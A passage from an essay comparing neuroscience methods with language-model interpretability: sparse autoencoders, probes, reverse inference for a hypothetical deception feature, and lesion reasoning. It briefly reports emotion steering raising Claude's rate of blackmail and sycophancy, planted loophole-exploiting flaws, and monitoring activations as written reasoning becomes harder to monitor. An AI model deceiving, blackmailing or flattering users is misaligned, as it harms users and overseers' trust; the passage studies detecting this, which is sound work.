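- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To store an input, the network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the stored pair is (1, 0) and the three readings are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two values of −0.5 are interference, caused by the overlap between the directions. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, changes the readings to (1, 0, 0), matching the original input. Two units can therefore store three features without error, provided that only one is active at a time.

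If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are (0.5, 0.5, −1). The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the output contains the right two features, each at half its strength. If feature 2 is instead active at 0.4, its reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The ReLU changes that to 0 as well, so feature 2 is missing from the output even though it was present. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and every reading is 0.

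How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on one input in 100, independently of the others, two or more will overlap on about three inputs in 10,000. A network that gave features 1 and 2 perpendicular directions and dropped feature 3 would be wrong on one input in 100, over 30 times as often. If each feature is active half the time, overlaps occur on half of all inputs, as often as the errors from dropping feature 3. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. When features were common, the networks represented the most important ones and ignored the rest. When features were rare, they represented extra ones, in arrangements that included triangles and pentagons.

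Someone recording the first of the two units would see it rise for feature 1 and fall for features 2 and 3, and might well report mixed selectivity. But the similarity is limited. Superposition stores two features as the sum of what each contributes alone, which doesn't help a downstream unit detect when exactly one of them is present. The neurons Rigotti and colleagues recorded in monkeys did help with such combinations, because their responses to them were not sums. The monkeys' brains also represented a few variables in many dimensions, whereas superposition represents many features in few. Finally, superposition depends on most features being absent most of the time, while the monkeys' task always had a first picture, a second picture and a rule.

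How a researcher should treat a mixed unit depends on why it is mixed. If the cause is superposition, separating the features recovers what the network stored, but if the unit mixes variables the way neurons in the prefrontal cortex do, separating them discards the combinations that made the code useful.

### A theory of the visual cortex becomes a tool

The usual method for undoing superposition began as a theory about the brain. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular orientations. They proposed that the cortex represents each image as a sum of as few patterns as possible from a learned set. They trained a program to do this with small patches of photographs of natural scenes. The patterns it learned were small, oriented and edge-like, similar to the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel had mapped.

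A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to the activations of a network. It takes a list of activations *x*, computes a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds *x* from it:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is one entry in the dictionary, a direction in activation space, and each number in *z* is the amount of that entry in the current activations. In the general form that Leask and colleagues give, training minimises

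‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λS*(*z*) + *αL*

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it penalises lost information. *S*(*z*) penalises using many entries at once, commonly by adding up the values in *z*, and *λ* sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some versions add *L*, with a small weight *α*, to bring entries that have stopped activating back into use. A popular variant, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values in *z*.

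This formula doesn't measure what the network does next with *x*, or whether a person can understand the entries. Sparsity is an assumption about features, and readable entries are a welcome by-product. Olshausen and Field could test their assumption against receptive fields that physiologists had measured independently. But nobody has an independent list of the features in a language model, so researchers have had to judge dictionaries in other ways.

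The most common way to check whether entries are real is to read them, and many are very readable. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active for mentions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text. This is a much harder test than the one that BERT's song-title unit failed, and it seems unlikely that an entry that passes it is entirely a product of the method.

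Readability alone is weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the network, because researchers have found plausible labels even for dictionary entries from untrained networks. A stronger test is to rebuild the dictionary under slightly different conditions and check whether the same entries reappear.

### What changes when the dictionary changes

Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not divide further. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, on one layer of the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

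Small dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of those 657 was active for the phrase "make sure". On text containing that phrase, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error rose by about twice as much as the larger one's, so the extra entry captured something really present in the activations.

Larger dictionaries had the opposite fault, because they contained compounds. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and its sparsity penalty is lower. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, describing a blue square with both incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" entry gives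 the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore pushes the method towards reporting a "blue square" feature even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for compounds in the real dictionaries by training a second sparse autoencoder on the entries of the first. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. It split an entry for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model given a description of the parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

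This is good evidence that many entries are not basic, but the parts may not be basic either. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the entries, and they came from a method with the same preference for sparsity. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and do not claim to have found the right one. That is sensible advice for using the method as a tool, but it gives less reason to hope that the method can list a network's parts.

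Changing only the random starting point is a more controlled test, because the data, dictionary size and penalty stay the same. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that dictionaries trained from different starting points can contain substantially different entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They checked how often each entry from one run had a close match in the other 95.

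About 52% of the entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Removing a sample of the entries that kept reappearing damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatically written descriptions of unstable entries tended to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable entries more often mentioned phrases and meanings.

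The count of stable entries depends partly on how similar two entries must be to count as the same. Gerasimov and colleagues accepted a match when the cosine of the angle between two directions was at least 0.7, which allows them to be up to about 45 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space this large would almost never be that close, so the matches are not coincidences, but a match this loose doesn't show that every pair is the same feature. The count also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older design had almost no unstable entries, but its reconstruction was worse.

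Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable entries, as a group, kept to roughly the same region of activation space from run to run, and only the individual directions within it changed. To see how this could happen, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. An entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the plane itself was partly recoverable. Twenty directions in a plane can be combined in many ways to describe the same point, and the starting point of training determines which description the autoencoder learns. This is a smaller version of the problem of arbitrary axes in a linear layer.

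Gerasimov and colleagues measure the effective dimension of the shared region in GPT-2 at around 60% of the whole space, so knowing the region rules out less than the word "subspace" might suggest. They say that they have demonstrated one possible cause of instability and have not shown that it explains every unstable entry.

Even a stable entry may be an artefact of the method. All 96 dictionaries were trained to favour sparsity, which could produce a single entry for "blue square" every time instead of separate entries for "blue" and "square". Repeating the training rules out luck in the starting point but not a bias shared by every run. An entry would be best supported if it appeared across different seeds, sizes and types of autoencoder, and if removing it changed the network's output.

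### Cells and connections, or states of a population

When individual directions change but the region they occupy does not, we might ask whether individual parts were the right thing to look for. Neuroscientists have argued about this for decades. David Barack and John Krakauer named the two sides in *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021).

The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes and named the synapse. It explains cognition by specific neurons, the operations they perform and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, whose networks store memories as stable patterns of activity across all their units. It treats the activity of a whole population as a point in a space and explains cognition by how that point moves, or by how one such space is transformed into another. On this view, the roles of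 individual neurons are secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition.

Two years later, Zou, Phan and colleagues adopted the Hopfieldian view by name in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They placed mechanistic interpretability, with its units and circuits, on the Sherringtonian side and proposed to start from representations instead. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they recorded a model's activations on pairs of prompts, one asking it to be honest and the other dishonest. They then computed the direction along which the differences within pairs varied most. Measuring the model's activations on new text along that direction gave a score for honesty. They called the procedure "linear artificial tomography", a name that recalls brain scans.

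Because the researcher chooses the concept in advance, the method avoids the problem of unreadable entries, but it does not reveal which concepts the network has. The calculation returns a direction for almost any set of paired prompts, even if the pairs differ in a way the researcher did not intend. A direction labelled "honesty" could instead reflect the wording of the instruction. Zou, Phan and colleagues therefore had to test their directions on new inputs and check whether adding the directions to the activations changed behaviour.

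Sparse autoencoders combine elements of the Hopfieldian and Sherringtonian views. An entry is a direction in the space of population states, which sounds Hopfieldian, but researchers then use the entries as nodes and draw circuits between them, as a Sherringtonian would with neurons. Gerasimov and colleagues' results give some support to both approaches. Treating entries as parts looks reasonable for the half that nearly always return, but for the unstable tenth, the region is a better candidate for a part than any direction in it.

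Barack and Krakauer were writing about cognition in brains, where nobody can read all the connections. Anyone with a model's weights can read all of its connections, which removes one practical reason for preferring explanations based on populations. This access does not show that explanations based on cells and connections are better.

### Where the laboratories stand in late 2026

The leading laboratories have become less ambitious about sparse autoencoders. In a 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using them on practical tasks and announced that it was giving them lower priority (listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith, December 2025) describes the team's wider move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving specific safety problems.

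Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them "a valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates* for investigating worrying behaviour, such as signs that a model knows it is being tested. They also complained that a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of values to interpret, many of them about syntax. To address this, they averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A language model judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. But these features were worse than ordinary ones for picking out one turn from ten (74% against 95%), because ordinary features often record exact words.

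*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents another Anthropic method, which replaces the dictionary and its list *z* with a description in words. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so even plausible descriptions need the same independent checks as a dictionary.

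*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change in the aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing its causes. The update also mentions research that describes model cognition "at different levels of abstraction". A team with those priorities can use a dictionary of features because it helps an investigation, whether or not the features are the model's true parts.

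Some researchers have gone back to single units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, presented a car detector spreading its signal over dog units as an example of superposition. The essay calls that an error, because no later unit recovers the car signal from the combination. Cammarata also changed InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret. If so, much of the difficulty in interpreting the original units came from InceptionV1's design.

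For language models, the case rests more on estimates. In an essay, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of units in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on what counts as "one thing". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

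*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up experiments on a related model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the unit activations studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of units predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, most of which would be unrelated to the description.

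inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied by testing 23 models with the same limit on error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units for each token but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore involve a great many units even if every one had a clear label.

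Whether a unit has a single meaning also depends on whether one examines what activates it or what it contributes to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* and found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One unit in Llama 3.1 is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A dictionary of features would list two for this unit if it were based on what activates the unit, but only one if it were based on what the unit adds to the output.

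## If information can be read out of a network, does the network use it, and what state is it in?

Researchers often say that a network "encodes" or "represents" something, such as the location of a city or the honesty of a reply. They usually mean that they can work out the property from the network's activations. But both words also suggest that later parts of the network read the information and use it, since people write codes for someone to read. If the property is a mental one, such as fear or an intention to deceive, people may also conclude that the network is in that state whenever the matching activity appears. Neuroscientists have drawn both conclusions about brains and have learned a good deal about when they are wrong.

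### Decoding a brain and probing a model

*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) explains brain decoding with an imaginary experiment. A volunteer in a scanner looks at striped patterns at two different angles. The scanner uses functional MRI to measure blood oxygen, a rough guide to neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers choose to analyse part of the primary visual cortex (V1). If that part contains 200 voxels, each viewing gives them 200 numbers, which they treat as a point in a space with 200 dimensions.

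They then train a classifier on some of the viewings to find a boundary between the points for the two angles. They test it on the viewings they held back, repeat this with different viewings held back, and average the results. If the classifier beats chance, they have decoded the angle from the brain activity.

Older analyses averaged activity over a whole region, which discards any pattern within it. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues could tell from such patterns in the visual system that a person was looking at a face, even after leaving out the area that many neuroscientists regarded as the brain's specialised module for faces.

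Interpretability researchers call the same kind of classifier a probe. To find out whether a language model represents tense, a researcher runs past-tense and present-tense sentences through it and records the activations *x* at one layer. A linear probe computes the score *w*·*x* + *b* and classifies a sentence as past tense if the score is positive. The researcher trains the probe to set *w* and *b*, then tests it on new sentences. The activations are exact, whereas a voxel combines the activity of many neurons. In both cases, though, success means that the activity differs between the two conditions in some way that a classifier can find.

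### Why readable information may go unused

Ritchie and colleagues use the term "decoder's dictum" for the claim that, if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, they have strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false, even if "represents" only means that a state carries information and plays a role in the system because it carries that information. The problem is that researchers rarely know which information their classifier has found.

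Their best examples come from V1, which neuroscientists understand unusually well. Neurons that respond most strongly to the same angle sit together in narrow columns, and a typical voxel is too coarse to resolve them. A classifier can still decode the angle, and there are competing explanations for this. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more columns of one kind than another, or the classifier may be detecting responses to the edges of the stimulus. Some of these differences would result only from how the scanner samples the tissue, so the brain could not use them.

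Classifiers decode motion better from V1 than from the visual area MT+, even though most neurons in MT+ encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion. A researcher who ranked the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly conclude that V1 is the more specialized for motion.

One way to test whether the brain uses decodable information is to compare decoding with behaviour. If people use the information in a brain region to sort pictures into categories, they should respond faster to pictures that a classifier can easily categorise from that region's activity. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson tested this prediction in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (2018). They could decode a picture's category throughout the visual brain, but activity in only some of those regions predicted how people categorised it. The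 link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

This narrows the list of candidates but is still a correlation. A region could track how hard a picture is to recognise without contributing to the decision. Ritchie and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour is not enough either.

### Three controls for probes

Researchers probing language models had the same problem, and by 2021 they had developed several ways to deal with it. Hewitt and Liang worried in 2019 that a probe might learn to do the task itself, which would make its accuracy weak evidence about the network. They designed "control tasks" in which every word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because the researchers made up the labels, the network can't have learned them, and a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe with a hidden layer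 learned the random labels almost as well as real parts of speech. A linear probe did just as well on parts of speech but much worse on the random labels, so its accuracy was better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores the probe's "selectivity", which gave that word from visual neuroscience another meaning.

In 2021 Ravichander and colleagues tested whether networks keep information that they do not need. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense could not help. Probes could still read the property from the activations. The networks had passed much of this information along from the ready-made word vectors they started with. In artificial data, probes could even recover properties that the researchers had distributed at random. Training rewards a network for correct answers,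 so it usually does not remove information that does no harm.

Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly in the same year with "amnesic probing", which removes the information and measures what changes. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations and then erased the direction it relied on. If *w* is a direction of length 1, the erased version of *x* is

*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*

For example, if *x* = (3, 4) and *w* = (1, 0), then *x*′ is (0, 4). They repeated this erasure with new probes until no linear probe could find the property, then let BERT finish its calculation and measured how much worse its word predictions became. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT depended on it.

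Erasing information is also an imperfect test. The directions that carry a word's part of speech also carry other facts about the word, so losing those facts may cause some of the damage. A later layer might also recover the property in a way that a linear probe cannot. Still, removing the information at least tests whether the network uses it, and Hu and colleagues recommend doing this as the normal next step after a successful probe.

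### A map of the world, or the company that words keep

Studies increasingly combine probes with interventions on the directions those probes identify. Some also make a stricter comparison, testing whether the property would be readable without the network's processing.

In 2024 Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations of Llama-2, a Meta language model, when the model processed only the place's name. They described this as one of "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors instead of activations. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the name.

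The usual score for such predictions is *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Llama-2 scored about 0.88, and the averaged word vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59. Barenholtz also tried using a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so that towns with the same name do not share one. Those vectors scored 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2 on the same places.

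Fixed word associations can predict location this well because places in the same part of the world share vocabulary. Names of eastern places, for instance, have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising". Guessing the average position for each place's country already gives an *R*² of 0.96, so a high score is weak evidence of a map. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, although that was well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, probes on every kind of vector, including Llama-2's activations, did worse on that continent than guessing its average position.

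Llama-2 still did better, with half of its predictions falling within about 760 km of the right place, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. The comparison could not show that language models lack models of the world, and Barenholtz does not claim that it does. But it means that "the model represents where cities are" could describe at least two things. The model may contain something like a map, or it may encode very accurately which words tend to appear together.

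### From activity to a state of mind

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack described a common mistake in reports of brain scans. Suppose earlier experiments found activity in a certain region when people were afraid. In a new experiment on shopping, the region is active, and the researchers conclude that the shoppers were afraid. Poldrack called this reverse inference. It is not logically valid, because the region may also be active when people are surprised, interested, or just paying attention.

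It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. If *S* is the mental state and *A* is the activity, then

P(*S* | *A*) = P(*A* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*A* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*A* | not *S*) P(not *S*)]

Experiments that map brain regions to mental states mostly estimate P(*A* | *S*), the chance of activity given the state. To infer the state from the activity, a researcher also needs to know how often the activity occurs without the state and how common the state is to begin with. Poldrack used a database of published experiments to do this calculation for Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. If we start with a 50% chance that a task involves language, activity in Broca's area raises that chance only to 69%, because many other tasks also activate the area.

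The same calculation applies to a feature in a language model. Imagine that researchers find a "deception" feature that is active in 90% of a model's deceptive replies and only 5% of its honest ones, and that 1% of all replies are deceptive. Out of 10,000 replies, we would expect:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

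The feature is active in 585 replies, and 90 of those (about 15%) are deceptive. So when this apparently excellent feature is active, the model is probably being honest.

The result depends heavily on how common deception is. Researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples, where 95% of the replies with an active feature would be deceptive. That figure would not carry over to ordinary use, where deception is rarer, even though the feature is the same. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the remaining deceptive replies. If the feature were active in 0.5% of honest replies instead of 5%, the share of replies with an active feature that are deceptive would rise from 15% to about 65%, whereas catching every deceptive reply would raise it only to 17%. When the feature is inactive, the chance of deception falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

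These figures depend on measuring the two rates, which is harder for a model than for a person in a scanner. To label replies as deceptive, researchers need a way to recognise deception that does not rely on the feature. Instructing a model to lie has the same weakness as the paired prompts for honesty in *Representation Engineering*, since the feature may respond to the instruction. The feature may also respond to deception as a topic. A model summarising a fraud trial would probably represent deception even if its summary were honest.

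The label on a direction also depends on what the researchers compared. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 language models by subtracting the average activation for control sentences from the average for sentences about pain. The direction seemed largely separate from fear and from other negative emotions, with cosines of 0.12 and 0.21, fairly close to a right angle. But the control sentences included frightening and unhappy ones, so the subtraction had removed much of what pain has in common with fear and unhappiness. A second version of the paper used neutral sentences as the baseline, and the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77, so activity along that second direction could easily come from a sentence about fear.

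### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew et al., 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, involves both of these inferences. The researchers had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and told it never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. According to Barenholtz, they used 100 topics and 12 stories for each combination of topic and emotion, or about 205,000 stories. To find the vector for "desperate", the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average over all the others. They also removed the main directions of variation in neutral dialogues, since those have little to do with emotion.

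*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the researchers' findings. Related emotions have similar vectors, and the main axes of variation roughly match how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other person's. Adding the vectors to the model's activations changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved, for example by blackmailing someone or being sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear).

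The study is convincing in large part because of the manipulation, which shows that changing activity along these directions can change what the model does. A probe alone could not show this, but steering also needs careful interpretation.

The evidence from reading the vectors is weaker than it looks, because a story can contain many words associated with an emotion without naming it. For example, a story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife is full of words that tend to appear near "desperate". The ban on naming emotions may therefore not have made the vectors reflect concepts instead of words, as it was meant to. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that a different model had written to the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Averaged static word vectors identified the right emotion in 41–51% of stories on new topics, compared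 with 8% for guessing. The vectors for the emotions' names alone, without any training on stories, identified it in 28–33%.

*Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also keeps emotion words out of its input texts. According to its summary, differences in activations "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself". That seems too strong, because the researchers guided the model to express different emotions, and the guidance also differed between the conditions.

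Some of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests better answer the objection about vocabulary because they change one quantity in a scenario while keeping the wording almost the same. Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot reproduce the results of these tests or the effects of steering, and thinks both are more likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

These findings don't show that activity along the "desperate" vector means Claude is desperate. The vectors for the present speaker overlap with those from stories about other people, so the same activity could reflect a character in a novel, an upset user or the tone of the model's own reply. A concept can also influence behaviour without describing the writer's state, as when a crime novelist draws on a detailed concept of murderous rage without being enraged. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the vectors as encoding "the broad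 concept of a particular emotion" and call the effects on behaviour "functional emotions", without implying that the model feels anything.

Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford, suggests that a kind of "psychiatric monitoring and intervention" could be useful for language models. It expresses more doubt about whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains. Monitoring could work even if we don't know the answer to that, or whether models have feelings, because activity along the "desperate" vector is worth watching if it makes blackmail more likely.

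### An MRI for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the comparison with medicine prominent. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described the field's goal as a very precise MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He hoped for a "brain scan" likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use MRI, scanning to diagnose a disease, treating it, and scanning again to check whether the treatment is working. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

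A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an MRI scan does not do what Amodei wants. It can detect blood flow and show which brain areas are associated with a task, but it cannot trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. They think the analogy supports studying patterns across many units, as they prefer to do. This is the approach of *Representation Engineering*, which Hendrycks helped develop.

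Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about MRI, but its coarseness is a limit of scanners that does not apply to models. The limit Poldrack described, that different states can produce the same activity, applies to models too.

They also argue that a full explanation may be impossible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and a one-paragraph summary of what they do would probably leave out the unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. This is a serious objection to trying to explain a model fully, but a weaker one to testing it for a specific problem. A doctor can detect a broken leg without a complete theory of the patient, and a test for deception only has to answer one question. But the test may still miss unusual cases, such as a kind of deception that was not among the examples its developers used.

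They also cite the field's track record. When Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline that also reads the model's activations. The result counts against one way of finding features, but in favour of a form of scanning that takes little compute.

Doctors trust a scan because others have compared scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. Amodei's essay describes a small experiment of this kind. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such experiments can provide the rates needed for reverse inference, at least for flaws that people know how to plant.

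By December 2026, checking models' internal states had become more necessary. Lindsey explains that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is partly why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on monitoring activations and investigating past misbehaviour.

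The same reading is much stronger evidence in an investigation than in routine monitoring. Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and a company monitors a million replies with the imaginary deception feature. The feature would be active in about 50,000 of them, and only 90 of those would be deceptive. That could still help the company decide which replies to examine, but it wouldn't justify accusing the model of lying. An investigator starts with a much smaller set of suspicious cases. If the chance that the model was being deceptive is already one in three, and the feature is as reliable in such cases as in ordinary ones, finding it active raises the chance to 90%.

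## If removing a part spoils a behaviour, does that part produce it?

Before anyone could record activity in a living human brain, doctors learned what its regions do by studying people with brain damage. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca linked damage in the left frontal lobe to trouble producing speech, and Carl Wernicke linked damage in the left temporal lobe to trouble understanding it. According to *One hundred years of neuropsychology*, Wernicke thought that the frontal area held "motor images" of words and the temporal area held their "sound images". He attributed another speech disorder to damage in the fibres between the two areas.

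Neuroscientists call damage to part of a brain a lesion. Interpretability researchers who ablate part of a network often borrow the word, along with the inference that a part must produce a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. An ablation is better evidence than a recording because it shows that the part makes a difference. But the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out decades ago that removing a resistor from a radio can make it howl, which doesn't mean that the resistor's job is to suppress howling.

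### From one patient to a double dissociation

In a famous case, surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, from a patient known as H.M., and afterwards he could barely form new memories. Brenda Milner and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring them. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls this kind of study only "quasi-experimental", because researchers cannot rule out that something else about the patient explains the loss.

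Researchers also need to know whether the damage affected one ability in particular. In a single dissociation, damage to region *a* impairs function *A* but not function *B*. This can happen even if *a* has no special connection with *A*. If *A* is harder than *B*, any general loss of capacity will affect it first. In a double dissociation, there is also a second region, *b*, where damage impairs *B* but not *A*. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, because *A* and *B* would each have to be harder than the other. For this reason, many neuroscientists have treated double dissociation as the gold standard for showing that damage has a specific effect.

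Human lesions are also hard to interpret. Bell and Bultitude note in *Methods matter* (2018) that strokes follow the blood supply, so they rarely damage exactly the region a researcher wants to study. Researchers typically test patients days, weeks or years after the injury, by which time the brain may have reorganised.

Artificial networks have neither problem, since an experimenter can ablate exactly one part and test the network immediately. But even when the damage is precise, inferring what a part does from the effects of removing it can give the wrong answer. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a network based on the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. They then applied each standard form of lesion reasoning to the results. All of them,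 including double dissociation, "readily misattributed function to structure".

Removing a part can spoil a behaviour that the part doesn't produce, because damage in one place changes activity elsewhere. Suppose that cutting one cable in a house turns off the lights but not the oven, and cutting another turns off the oven but not the lights. This is a double dissociation, but neither cable produces light or heat. The result shows that the lights and the oven depend on different things, which is a weaker conclusion but often a useful one.

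Some lesions undo the effects of others. In the Sprague effect, a cat that has lost the visual cortex on one side of its brain stops responding to things on the opposite side. If a surgeon then damages the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, the cat starts responding again. The usual explanation is that the two colliculi inhibit each other, and losing the cortex leaves one too weak to compete. A researcher who saw only the first result might have concluded that the cortex produces the response, but the cat responds without that cortex after the second operation.

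In a companion paper, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell reproduced paradoxical effects like this in models. In a simple network that could reproduce normal, damaged and restored behaviour, they could still use lesion effects to work out reliably which structures contributed to which functions. Their method required knowing how the structures were connected. That is a severe limitation for brains but much less of one for AI models, whose weights researchers can read.

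### A song that came back

The timing of the damage matters too. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions in zebra finches and rats. In the finches, they studied Nif, a brain area that sends signals to HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the song.

When the researchers silenced Nif with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were badly degraded, like the babbling of young birds. When the researchers destroyed Nif permanently, the birds began singing again two days later, and their songs were similar to their original ones. They had not practised in between, so they could not have relearned the song.

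To find out what had happened, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC fell sharply and its pattern during singing changed, but both the activity and the song recovered over the next few days. In a computer model of HVC, losing the input from Nif left many neurons below their firing threshold, and letting the neurons adjust their own excitability restored their firing sequence. So silencing Nif seems to have spoiled the song by disturbing HVC, which could produce the song without Nif once its activity had recovered.

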